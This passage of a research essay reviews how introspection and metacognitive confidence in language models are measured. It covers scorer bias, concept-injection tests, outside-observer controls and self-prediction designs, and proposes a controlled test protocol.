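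Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, has the same problem. It appeared in April, before the correction, and uses the same kind of questions, the same token probabilities and the same M-ratio. Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Cacioli tested Llama 3 8B in a compressed format and a 16-bit format on the same 3,000 questions, and found that the order of four subjects by M-ratio in one format was unrelated to their order in the other, while their order by AUROC was identical. The table adds the $d'$ that each AUROC implies under the usual bell-curve assumptions.

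| Subject | AUROC, compressed | Implied $d'$ | Published $d'$ | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.54 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 1.35 | 1.44 |

The published $d'$ should measure how well the model answers questions, but it roughly matches the value implied by the AUROC of the model's confidence. The M-ratios therefore divide one noisy estimate by another of nearly the same quantity, and several of the $d'$ values in the denominators are below 0.5.

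Cacioli concluded that the change of format had rearranged the model's metacognition, but the paper's figures show a rearrangement even when the format stayed the same. Science had the model's lowest M-ratio (0.788) in the original study and its highest on new questions in the same compressed format. Cacioli had meanwhile trained the model to be more confident when it was right about science, to correct the supposed weakness, and the training didn't improve meta-d′. Cacioli attributes this to the mismatch between formats, but the low M-ratio in the original study may not have reflected a real weakness.

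The stable AUROC ranking is slightly better evidence. In the 16-bit format, history and geography differ by only 0.004, so the exact match in order is partly luck.

### The biased scorer

The corrected study replaces the M-ratio with Dayan's meta-$I$ divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. This measure doesn't require a two-way choice. Cacioli sorts the confidence values into eight bins and, like Dayan, shuffles them to correct for chance.

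In the second version, the new measure showed that the more accurate of the four models had less informative confidence on trivia questions. Mistral 7B was the least accurate (43%), but its confidence was the most informative, removing 33% of the uncertainty. Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate (60%), and its confidence was the least informative, removing only 14%. The other two models followed the same reversed order. Cacioli warned that better models might simply make subtler mistakes, which are harder to detect from confidence.

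The pattern came largely from the program that marked the answers. It accepted an answer only if it matched a listed one or closely resembled it, so it could reject a correct answer for being part of a longer sentence. This penalized the wordiest model, evidently Mistral, whose scores fell by far the most after the correction:

| Subject | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
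|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.308 | 0.192 | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| Arts | 0.337 | 0.213 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Geography | 0.315 | 0.184 | 0.065 | 0.084 |
| Science | 0.286 | 0.148 | 0.084 | 0.079 |

One plausible reason is that long answers also differ from short ones in average token probability. Confidence would then have predicted an answer's length, and therefore the program's mark, as well as whether the answer was true.

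With the corrected marks, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness is −.80 on the trivia questions and zero on the second set. With four models, a correlation of at least .80 in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time. Cacioli withdraws the claim of an inverse relationship in the paper's third version.

Several other results still hold. The informativeness of confidence varies about twofold between models, and science is the weakest subject for all four. Raising the temperature lowers accuracy but barely changes how informative confidence is, except in the base version of Llama 3, where confidence becomes more informative. High temperatures make a model choose unlikely words more often, and a low token probability may reveal these accidental choices. Keeping only the half of answers with the highest confidence also raises accuracy, from 47.8% to 74.0% for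 the base Llama model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma.

Even these figures are provisional, because people who checked a sample found that 18.4% of the answers the improved program still rejects are correct. The new measure also ranked the models exactly as AUROC did, and like AUROC it can't distinguish better monitoring from mistakes that are easier to spot. An M-ratio from a genuine two-choice task could make that distinction. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that created such tasks by converting multiple-choice questions into two-option questions.

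### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token probabilities let a researcher read a model's evidence directly, without any report from the model, just as an electrocardiogram records a heartbeat whether or not the person feels it. In a two-choice task, the gap $g$ between the scores for the two answers determines both which answer the model gives and how probable that answer is, as an ideal observer's evidence determines both its answer and its confidence. An M-ratio calculated from $g$ should therefore be close to 1 even if the model can't report anything about itself.

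Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, examine when answer scores behave like such evidence. They found that models allowed to abstain withheld their low-confidence answers almost optimally. This shows that a model can act on its uncertainty, but it doesn't need to be able to describe that uncertainty to do so.

Stated confidence is a report, but a crude one. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three favorite numbers accounted for 78 to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. GPT-5.2 most often said 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro said 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those, hardly more than its overall accuracy of 78%. (On a single set of questions, these figures would limit its AUROC to about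 0.57. Dai and Wang report 0.79 as an average over three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with them.)

The preference for round numbers persisted when the researchers changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, over 70% of ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, some models often gave numbers that were not on the scale.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20 because it gave every model a higher M-ratio. But their $d'$, like Cacioli's, measures how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers. They calculate meta-d′ with the same formula at another threshold, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the first-order evidence the confidence ratings reflect. The score can also change with the scale because the scale affects which ratings count as high confidence. Dai and Wang count ratings above 90% of the scale as high, and repeat the analysis with 95%.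 On the 0–100 scale, a habitual answer of 95 counts as high with the first threshold but not the second, while on a 0–10 scale only 10 counts as high with either. The clustering of ratings doesn't depend on these thresholds or on how the M-ratio is calculated.

A model could still produce its stated confidence by converting token probabilities into a round number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against this, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. This comparison gives the activations an advantage, because a probe can draw on thousands of numbers instead of six.

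The experiments that changed the activations are more convincing. When the researchers copied the activations at this line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the model reported less confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Changes at the position where the model begins its answer had no such effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question and stores the result before anyone asks for a rating. This evaluation isn't necessarily better than the token probabilities, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

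### Would an outsider be equally confident?

Servajean and Servajean don't claim that their models monitor themselves, and a high M-ratio wouldn't show that they do. A reader who knows nothing about the model can see that "a gorgeous, witty film" is easier to classify than "it has its moments", and can be more confident about the first. If the reader also sees the answer, its fluency or plausibility may help indicate whether it is correct.

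The mechanism in Gemma may work this way. Kumaran and colleagues included the model's answer in the prompt when they had it rate its confidence. They point out that this gives the same activations as when the model writes the answer itself. It also means that Gemma would process the same words identically if another model had written them. Gemma's confidence depends on an internal evaluation, but Gemma could be evaluating the text rather than itself.

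An outside observer should therefore rate the same answers. If another model's ratings separate the tested model's right answers from its wrong ones equally well, the tested model's own ratings are not evidence of privileged access, even if its M-ratio is high.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's success at answering questions. When they saw only the question, the models predicted each other's success about as well as their own. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

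This doesn't rule out private information, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of questions, and each predicts its own success 20 percentage points better than the other does on the remaining 15%. Each model's overall advantage would be only 3 points.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such an advantage in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained classifiers to predict a model's success on a question from either its own activations or another model's, recorded while the question was being read. Across all questions, a model's own activations predicted its success no better than another model's did. On questions where the models disagreed, its own activations were consistently better predictors for factual knowledge, but not for mathematics. The factual advantage makes sense, since whether a model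 has stored a particular fact depends on its training and isn't visible in the question.

That is some of the better evidence that models contain information about their own knowledge that an outsider lacks. But this evidence comes from a classifier, so we don't yet know whether the models' stated confidence depends on that information. Comparing a model's confidence ratings with an outsider's on the same kind of questions would help.

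### Confidence scored against an invalid test

Heartbeat researchers treat a close match between confidence and accuracy as insight. This works only if the test scores answers correctly, and the two-choice detection task may often score them wrongly because people feel the beat at different moments.

Adams and colleagues point out that someone who feels every heartbeat might get a perfect score by always choosing the series of tones closer to their heartbeat, but report low confidence because neither series quite fits. The low confidence is justified, but the researcher would conclude that the person lacks insight.

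The error can even reverse the result. Someone might feel their heartbeat when the "out of time" tones play. On 60 of 100 trials, they feel the beat clearly and answer confidently, but the researcher marks them wrong. On the other 40, they feel too little to tell, so they guess with low confidence and are right half the time under either answer key.

| Answer key | Correct answers | Confident when correct | Confident when wrong | Type 2 AUROC |
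|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's | 20 | 0% | 75% | 0.125 |
| The person's own timing | 80 | 75% | 0% | 0.875 |

The answers and ratings are the same in both rows. Under the researcher's key, the person appears systematically wrong about their own perception, although their confidence tracks it well.

The counting task has the opposite fault. Someone who knows their pulse and has a good sense of time can give an accurate count without feeling their heartbeat, and be justifiably confident in it. Their confidence would match their accuracy, but this would reflect insight into their arithmetic. A second-order score can't measure insight into perception if the first-order score it's built on doesn't measure perception.

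Cacioli's faulty marking program mis-scored Mistral's answers, as a bad answer key would mis-score a participant's. Asking for confidence ratings in a concept injection test could cause a subtler problem. If an injection merely weakens a model's default "no", as Sridharan proposed, a stronger injection could make the model say yes more often and rate each yes with more confidence. Meta-d′ could then be high even if the model had noticed nothing, because the same disturbance affects both the answers and the ratings. Confidence ratings can still reveal a trace that the answers miss, as they did in Ferrara's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, but they can't show that a yes was a report of an internal state.

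## How should an introspection test for language models be designed?

A researcher first has to decide which ability to test. Detecting a change, locating it, naming it and grading its strength are separate abilities, and a score that mixes them is hard to interpret. Suppose the claim is that a model can detect a change to its activations and distinguish it from a strange text, using information that a reader of the text lacks. This claim doesn't include naming the change, and it could be true whether or not the model represents its own states.

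On each trial, the model reads a short passage while the researcher either adds a concept vector to its activations or adds nothing. The model then writes one sentence about the passage and says whether anyone changed its activations. The sentence complicates the test because an injected concept may show up in it, but a model in ordinary use has nearly always written something before anyone asks about its state. The researcher stops the injection before the question begins, so the vector can't act directly on the answer. Ferrara points out that a still-active vector could also change how the model understands the question.

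The injection has to be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that the model stops making sense. Fornasiere and colleagues set both limits by experiment. Their range of strengths began just below the point at which a disturbance first affected the model's answers, and stopped before its accuracy on easy questions about the sentences fell below 95%.

### Strange passages and outside readers

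Half of the passages are plain, and the other half contain something odd, such as an order to relate everything to sushi. The researcher injects a concept into half of each kind, chosen at random, with 400 trials for each of the four combinations. In the three-way test by Singh and colleagues, a strange text always meant that there was no injection, so a reader could work out part of the answer. Here a reader can't tell from the passage whether there was an injection. Random assignment serves the same purpose as their shuffled labels, which a researcher would still need when testing states that arise without an injection.

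The strange passages should change the model's next-word probabilities about as much as the injections do. Ferrara adjusted random vectors until they changed these probabilities by the right amount, and a tester could adjust the passages similarly by making their odd instructions milder or more insistent.

The outside observer sees the passage and the model's sentence, and answers the same question in the third person. Ferrara's design calls for three observers, namely a fresh copy of the model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on other transcripts. The tested model has to beat the best of them:

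$$\text{margin} = d'_{\text{model}} - d'_{\text{best observer}}.$$

### Four invented respondents

The table shows how four imaginary respondents would do in the long run. The first four columns of figures are for plain passages. The injected concept sometimes shows in the sentence, so the observer says yes on 70% of injection trials and 30% of control trials, which gives a $d'$ of 1.05.

| Respondent | Yes, injection | Yes, no injection | $d'$ | Margin over observer | Yes, strange text only | $d'$ against strange text |
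|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | −1.05 | 100% | 0 |
| Reads the text | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 95% | −1.12 |
| Detects any oddity | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 1.12 | 70% | 0 |
| Has access, strict threshold | 10% | 0.1% | 1.81 | 0.76 | 0.1% | 1.81 |

Ranking by hits alone would put the respondent that always says yes at the top and the only one that meets the claim at the bottom. Ordinary control trials expose the respondent that always says yes. The second respondent would pass without an observer, because its $d'$ of 1.05 looks like real sensitivity. The researcher can confirm that it relies on the text by replacing the model's sentence with a fixed one on all trials. This lowers its $d'$ to zero but doesn't change that of the last two respondents.

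The oddity detector has the highest $d'$ and the largest margin, and only the strange passages reveal what it is doing. It may still be sensing its own activations without knowing what changed them. It fails the claim that this test was built for, but it might meet a weaker one. (A respondent could also do well in the last column by saying no to every strange passage, but it would then miss all the injections into those passages.)

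The respondent with access is right on only 55% of plain trials. Its threshold also makes its $d'$ hard to measure, because 400 control trials would most likely produce no false alarms at all. That would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and a $d'$ of about 1.15, hardly more than the observer's. The remedy is to show two passages with fixed text, inject into one, and ask which it was. On the usual assumptions, the share of correct answers is

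$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is 90% for a $d'$ of 1.81. With 400 such trials, the 95% interval for $d'$ runs from about 1.6 to 2.1.

OLMo 3.1 32B located disturbances well but rarely reported them, so it probably did have a strict threshold for reporting. Fornasiere and colleagues traced this to the later stages of training, which made the model answer "no" more often whenever a question had no clear answer, such as whether a coin the user had flipped landed on heads. The model had apparently become cautious in general, rather than learning to deny disturbances in particular.

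An injection that only makes the model more likely to say yes could also produce exactly the results in the last row, so the researcher also has to ask other questions on injection trials. Questions about coin flips are more useful here than questions whose answer is obviously no, because the model has no firm answer to them and even a small push towards yes should be visible.

Finally, a copy trained to report injections should take the same test as a positive control.

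### Wordings, scoring and the planned analysis

The choice of answer labels can matter more than the injection. Zou and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to name the altered word or answer "none". When there was no injection, the model correctly answered "none" 97% of the time if the words were labelled A to J in order, but 13% of the time if they were labelled with the digits 0 to 9 in random order. These figures seem to come from only 30 sets of words, but chance can't explain the difference between 29 correct answers and 4.

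A test should therefore use many wordings and average over them. Fornasiere and colleagues used 20 templates and at least 1,000 trials for each measurement. Singh and colleagues tried two wordings and based their main results on the one that reproduced Lindsey's finding. That was reasonable for checking whether the finding survived stricter controls, but it would exaggerate how often models have the ability. Researchers who want to pick the best layer, strength or wording should use separate trials for the choice and the final score. Rubin and colleagues did this in part of their study by choosing settings on two batches of data and scoring them on a third.

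Relabelling can also show whether a model already understands its answer options. Fornasiere and colleagues gave models labelled examples of dropout and noise, sometimes with the two names swapped. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B learned less well when the names were swapped, which suggests that they already associated the names with the correct examples to some extent.

One-word answers are easy to score. Longer answers need a scoring program that has been checked against human judgments, separately for each model. Cacioli did this check with 1,200 answers and found that the original program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. A limit on answer length can also lose usable answers. Ferrara allowed Qwen3-14B 128 tokens, which it used up on reasoning, and only 5 of its 384 trials produced a usable answer.

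Unusable answers are also more common when something has disturbed the model. In Ferrara's second set of trials, they made up 14.4% of responses after an alteration and 11.1% without one. Researchers should decide how to count unusable answers before seeing any results, and report the score with and without them. They should also set in advance the smallest margin that would matter, so that a null result can rule out a margin that large.

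It helps to run the whole analysis first on simulated respondents, including the four in the table. *metasignal* (2026), a software package that calculates 17 measures of metacognition, includes such an example. The simulated observer has a true $d'$ of 1.8 and bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answers, so its M-ratio should be 1. With 800 trials, the program estimates a $d'$ of 1.93 and an M-ratio of 0.955. So an M-ratio of 0.955 from a real model would not be evidence that its confidence is less than ideal.

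Probes need control trials too. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to find the altered sentence among nine, then tested it on unaltered activations. It was right 14.3% of the time, although chance is 11.1%. They couldn't explain the excess, so they drew no conclusion about how training changes the way a trace spreads. Without the control, they might have mistaken part of the excess for a trace of the injection.

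### When to include meta-d′

Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d′ for AI systems "whenever possible". In this design, it is suited to the question about two passages, where the model chooses one and then rates its confidence. Guggenmos recommends an accuracy of about 80%, so if a model is right 90% of the time, the researcher may have to weaken the injection. The confidence ratings also have to vary from trial to trial.

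| What the model is asked | Suitable measure of its confidence |
|---|---|
| Which of two passages changed | Meta-d′ and M-ratio |
| Which of ten passages changed | Type 2 AUROC |
| Whether anything changed, when it always gives the same answer | AUROC of confidence on injection trials against control trials |
| What the injected concept was, in its own words | Dayan's meta-$I$, with a validated scorer |

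*The future of metacognition research* notes that type 2 AUROC changes with task performance, so it is best to compare models at injection strengths that make them equally accurate.

Even a high M-ratio can't replace the observer or the strange passages, because it doesn't show where the model's evidence came from.

### Checking the test against other tests

Psychologists usually check whether two tests agree by correlating the scores across people. With one model, a researcher can correlate them across concepts instead. If the yes-or-no question and the two-passage question measure the same ability, the model should be best at locating the concepts it detects most often. A third task could let the model bet points on whether an injection occurred, so that it has to use the information and not only describe it.

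Such correlations can easily be too high, because some vectors disturb the model more than others and make every task easier. The researcher should therefore compare concepts whose vectors change the next-word probabilities by the same amount. The tasks should also be hard enough that scores vary, unlike the clue task in *Me, Myself, and π*, where scores were nearly perfect.

A discriminant check looks for unwanted agreement with tests of other things. The same trials can include one by asking what the passage says or how unusual it is. If the concepts that raise detection also raise ratings of how strange the text seems, the model may only be reporting that the text seems strange. Some studies lack this check where it is especially important. *Latent Introspection*, for example, acknowledges that it didn't test whether its signal distinguishes a change in the activations from a change in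 the input.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also checks whether a model's scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality agree with what the model does in realistic tasks. The equivalent check for introspection is whether a model that passes the test correctly describes its own choices.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) created two versions of one model that differ only in this respect. They repeated the experiment of Plunkett and colleagues on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 without training it to describe the random preferences, and saved copies of the model during the experiment.

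| Correlation | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Between its choices and the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Between its stated preferences and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The later copy chooses slightly better than the earlier one but describes its choices far better, so a sound test of self-description should give the two very different scores. A test that gives them similar scores is probably measuring something else. The test also requires random preferences. Even before training, most of the models described their own choices better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions.

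Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the difference inside the models. They trained 32 small add-ons on top of each saved copy, estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to describing, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate describers and 0.08 for the others (the 95% interval for the difference is 0.16 to 0.36). This fits the idea that an accurate description draws on the same stored preferences as the choice. But all the accurate models were built on one saved copy and all the inaccurate ones on the other, so the 64 models amount to a comparison of two copies, and we can infer little from the interval about whether the method would work elsewhere.

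### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Researchers can make some comparisons much more cleanly with language models than with people. They can reset a model after every trial, give identical text to an altered and an unaltered copy, and use a third copy as the observer. A person can't forget a question after hearing it, and gets tired after an hour of listening for heartbeats.

But running more copies of a model does not add participants. If the software always picks the most likely word, asking the same question 400 times should produce the same answer each time, which counts as one observation. The test therefore has to vary the passages, concepts and wordings, and the analysis has to treat them as samples too. Even then, a narrow interval applies only to the model tested. Ferrara tested eight models from seven developers and says that they are not a sample of models in general.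 For the same reason, a group average from Fleming's hierarchical method is hard to interpret when the group is whichever models were available.

Models' training data also contain a great deal of text about introspection. Lindsey notes that they include demonstrations of it, and newer models may have been trained on the published injection experiments as well. This exposure could make a model more likely to report injected thoughts, or better at describing them. A model couldn't use it to identify which trials have an injection, so it should affect the criterion more than $d'$. In the heartbeat counting task, by contrast, background knowledge alone can produce a good score.

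The most serious difference may be that an injection puts the model in an abnormal state, whereas a heartbeat test uses a signal that the body produces all the time. The injections that Rubin and colleagues found easiest to locate were four times the size of a typical activation. Lindsey and Ferrara both caution that results with imposed changes may not carry over to ordinary processing. One compromise is to copy in activations that the model produced while reading another passage. Each part of the altered state would then occur naturally, although the combination would still be unusual. Testing learned preferences, as in the Qwen3 experiment, avoids the problem, but it measures knowledge of a lasting tendency rather than of a passing state.

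### Predicting choices in a later session

A forum post from August 2026 proposes asking a model to predict its own behavior days ahead, instead of using injections. The test requires a system that keeps memories between conversations and a model version that doesn't change in the meantime. The researcher writes a list of questions in advance, each with two possible answers, such as which of two tasks the system will choose, and leaves out any where one answer is much more likely. The system makes its predictions and doesn't see them again, so it can't just act them out. Outside observers make their own predictions from the system's past conversations, and are given more of this history than the system itself retains. Later, someone who hasn't seen either set of predictions puts the system in those situations. The result is the system's accuracy minus the observers'.

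Nobody had run the test when the post appeared. The post gave a 65% chance that a system with memory would beat the observers. The proposal has two advantages. It uses no vector that could push the model towards answering yes, and its two-way choices with confidence ratings suit meta-d′ well.

A system can predict its own choice by making the choice now and reporting it, so the post goes too far in claiming that a correct prediction must come from a model of one's own dispositions because the choice hasn't happened yet. With this kind of simulation, which Binder and colleagues described, the system could predict better than every human observer without any knowledge of a present state. The observers should therefore include a fresh copy of the model, with the same conversations to read. If the copy predicts as well as the system does, the system's advantage over human observers comes from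 being the same model and not from anything it alone has access to.

The test would also need many questions. If the system is right 70% of the time and the observers 65%, and their errors are unrelated, 400 questions give a 95% interval of 5 points plus or minus about 6.5 for the difference, which is wide enough to include zero. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 1,400 questions, and someone has to stage each one in a later session.

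### What each control costs

| Control | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Trials without an injection | Twice as many trials |
| Strange passages | Twice as many again, and some work to match their effect to the injection's |
| Outside observers | One more answer per trial for each model, and labelled transcripts for a classifier |
| Trained positive control | A short training run (Ferrara used 800 examples) |
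| Many wordings | No extra trials, but less precision for each wording |
| Validated scorer | Hours of human judgment, or almost nothing for one-word answers |
| Later sessions | Weeks of waiting and a fixed model version |

The injection test needs 1,600 yes-or-no trials, 400 trials with two passages, and perhaps 800 with other questions. Two models acting as observers add 3,200 answers, for a total of 6,000 short answers per model. This is less than a tenth of the measurements in Ferrara's first study. Running fewer trials is risky. With 32 items per condition, Ferrara expected a 95% interval for $d'$ that was 1.235 wide, and at that precision the margin of 0.76 in the table would not be statistically significant.

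Access to a model's internals limits researchers more than computing time does. Only the developer of a closed model can inject anything into its activations, so Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude. Outsiders can still run self-prediction tests on closed models.

A researcher who can include only one part of the design should choose the question about two passages with fixed text. It avoids both the habit of saying yes and the strict threshold for doing so, and an outside reader couldn't work out the answer from the text. Making one passage strange and the other plain, and putting the injection into each half the time, would also reveal a model that only detects oddity.
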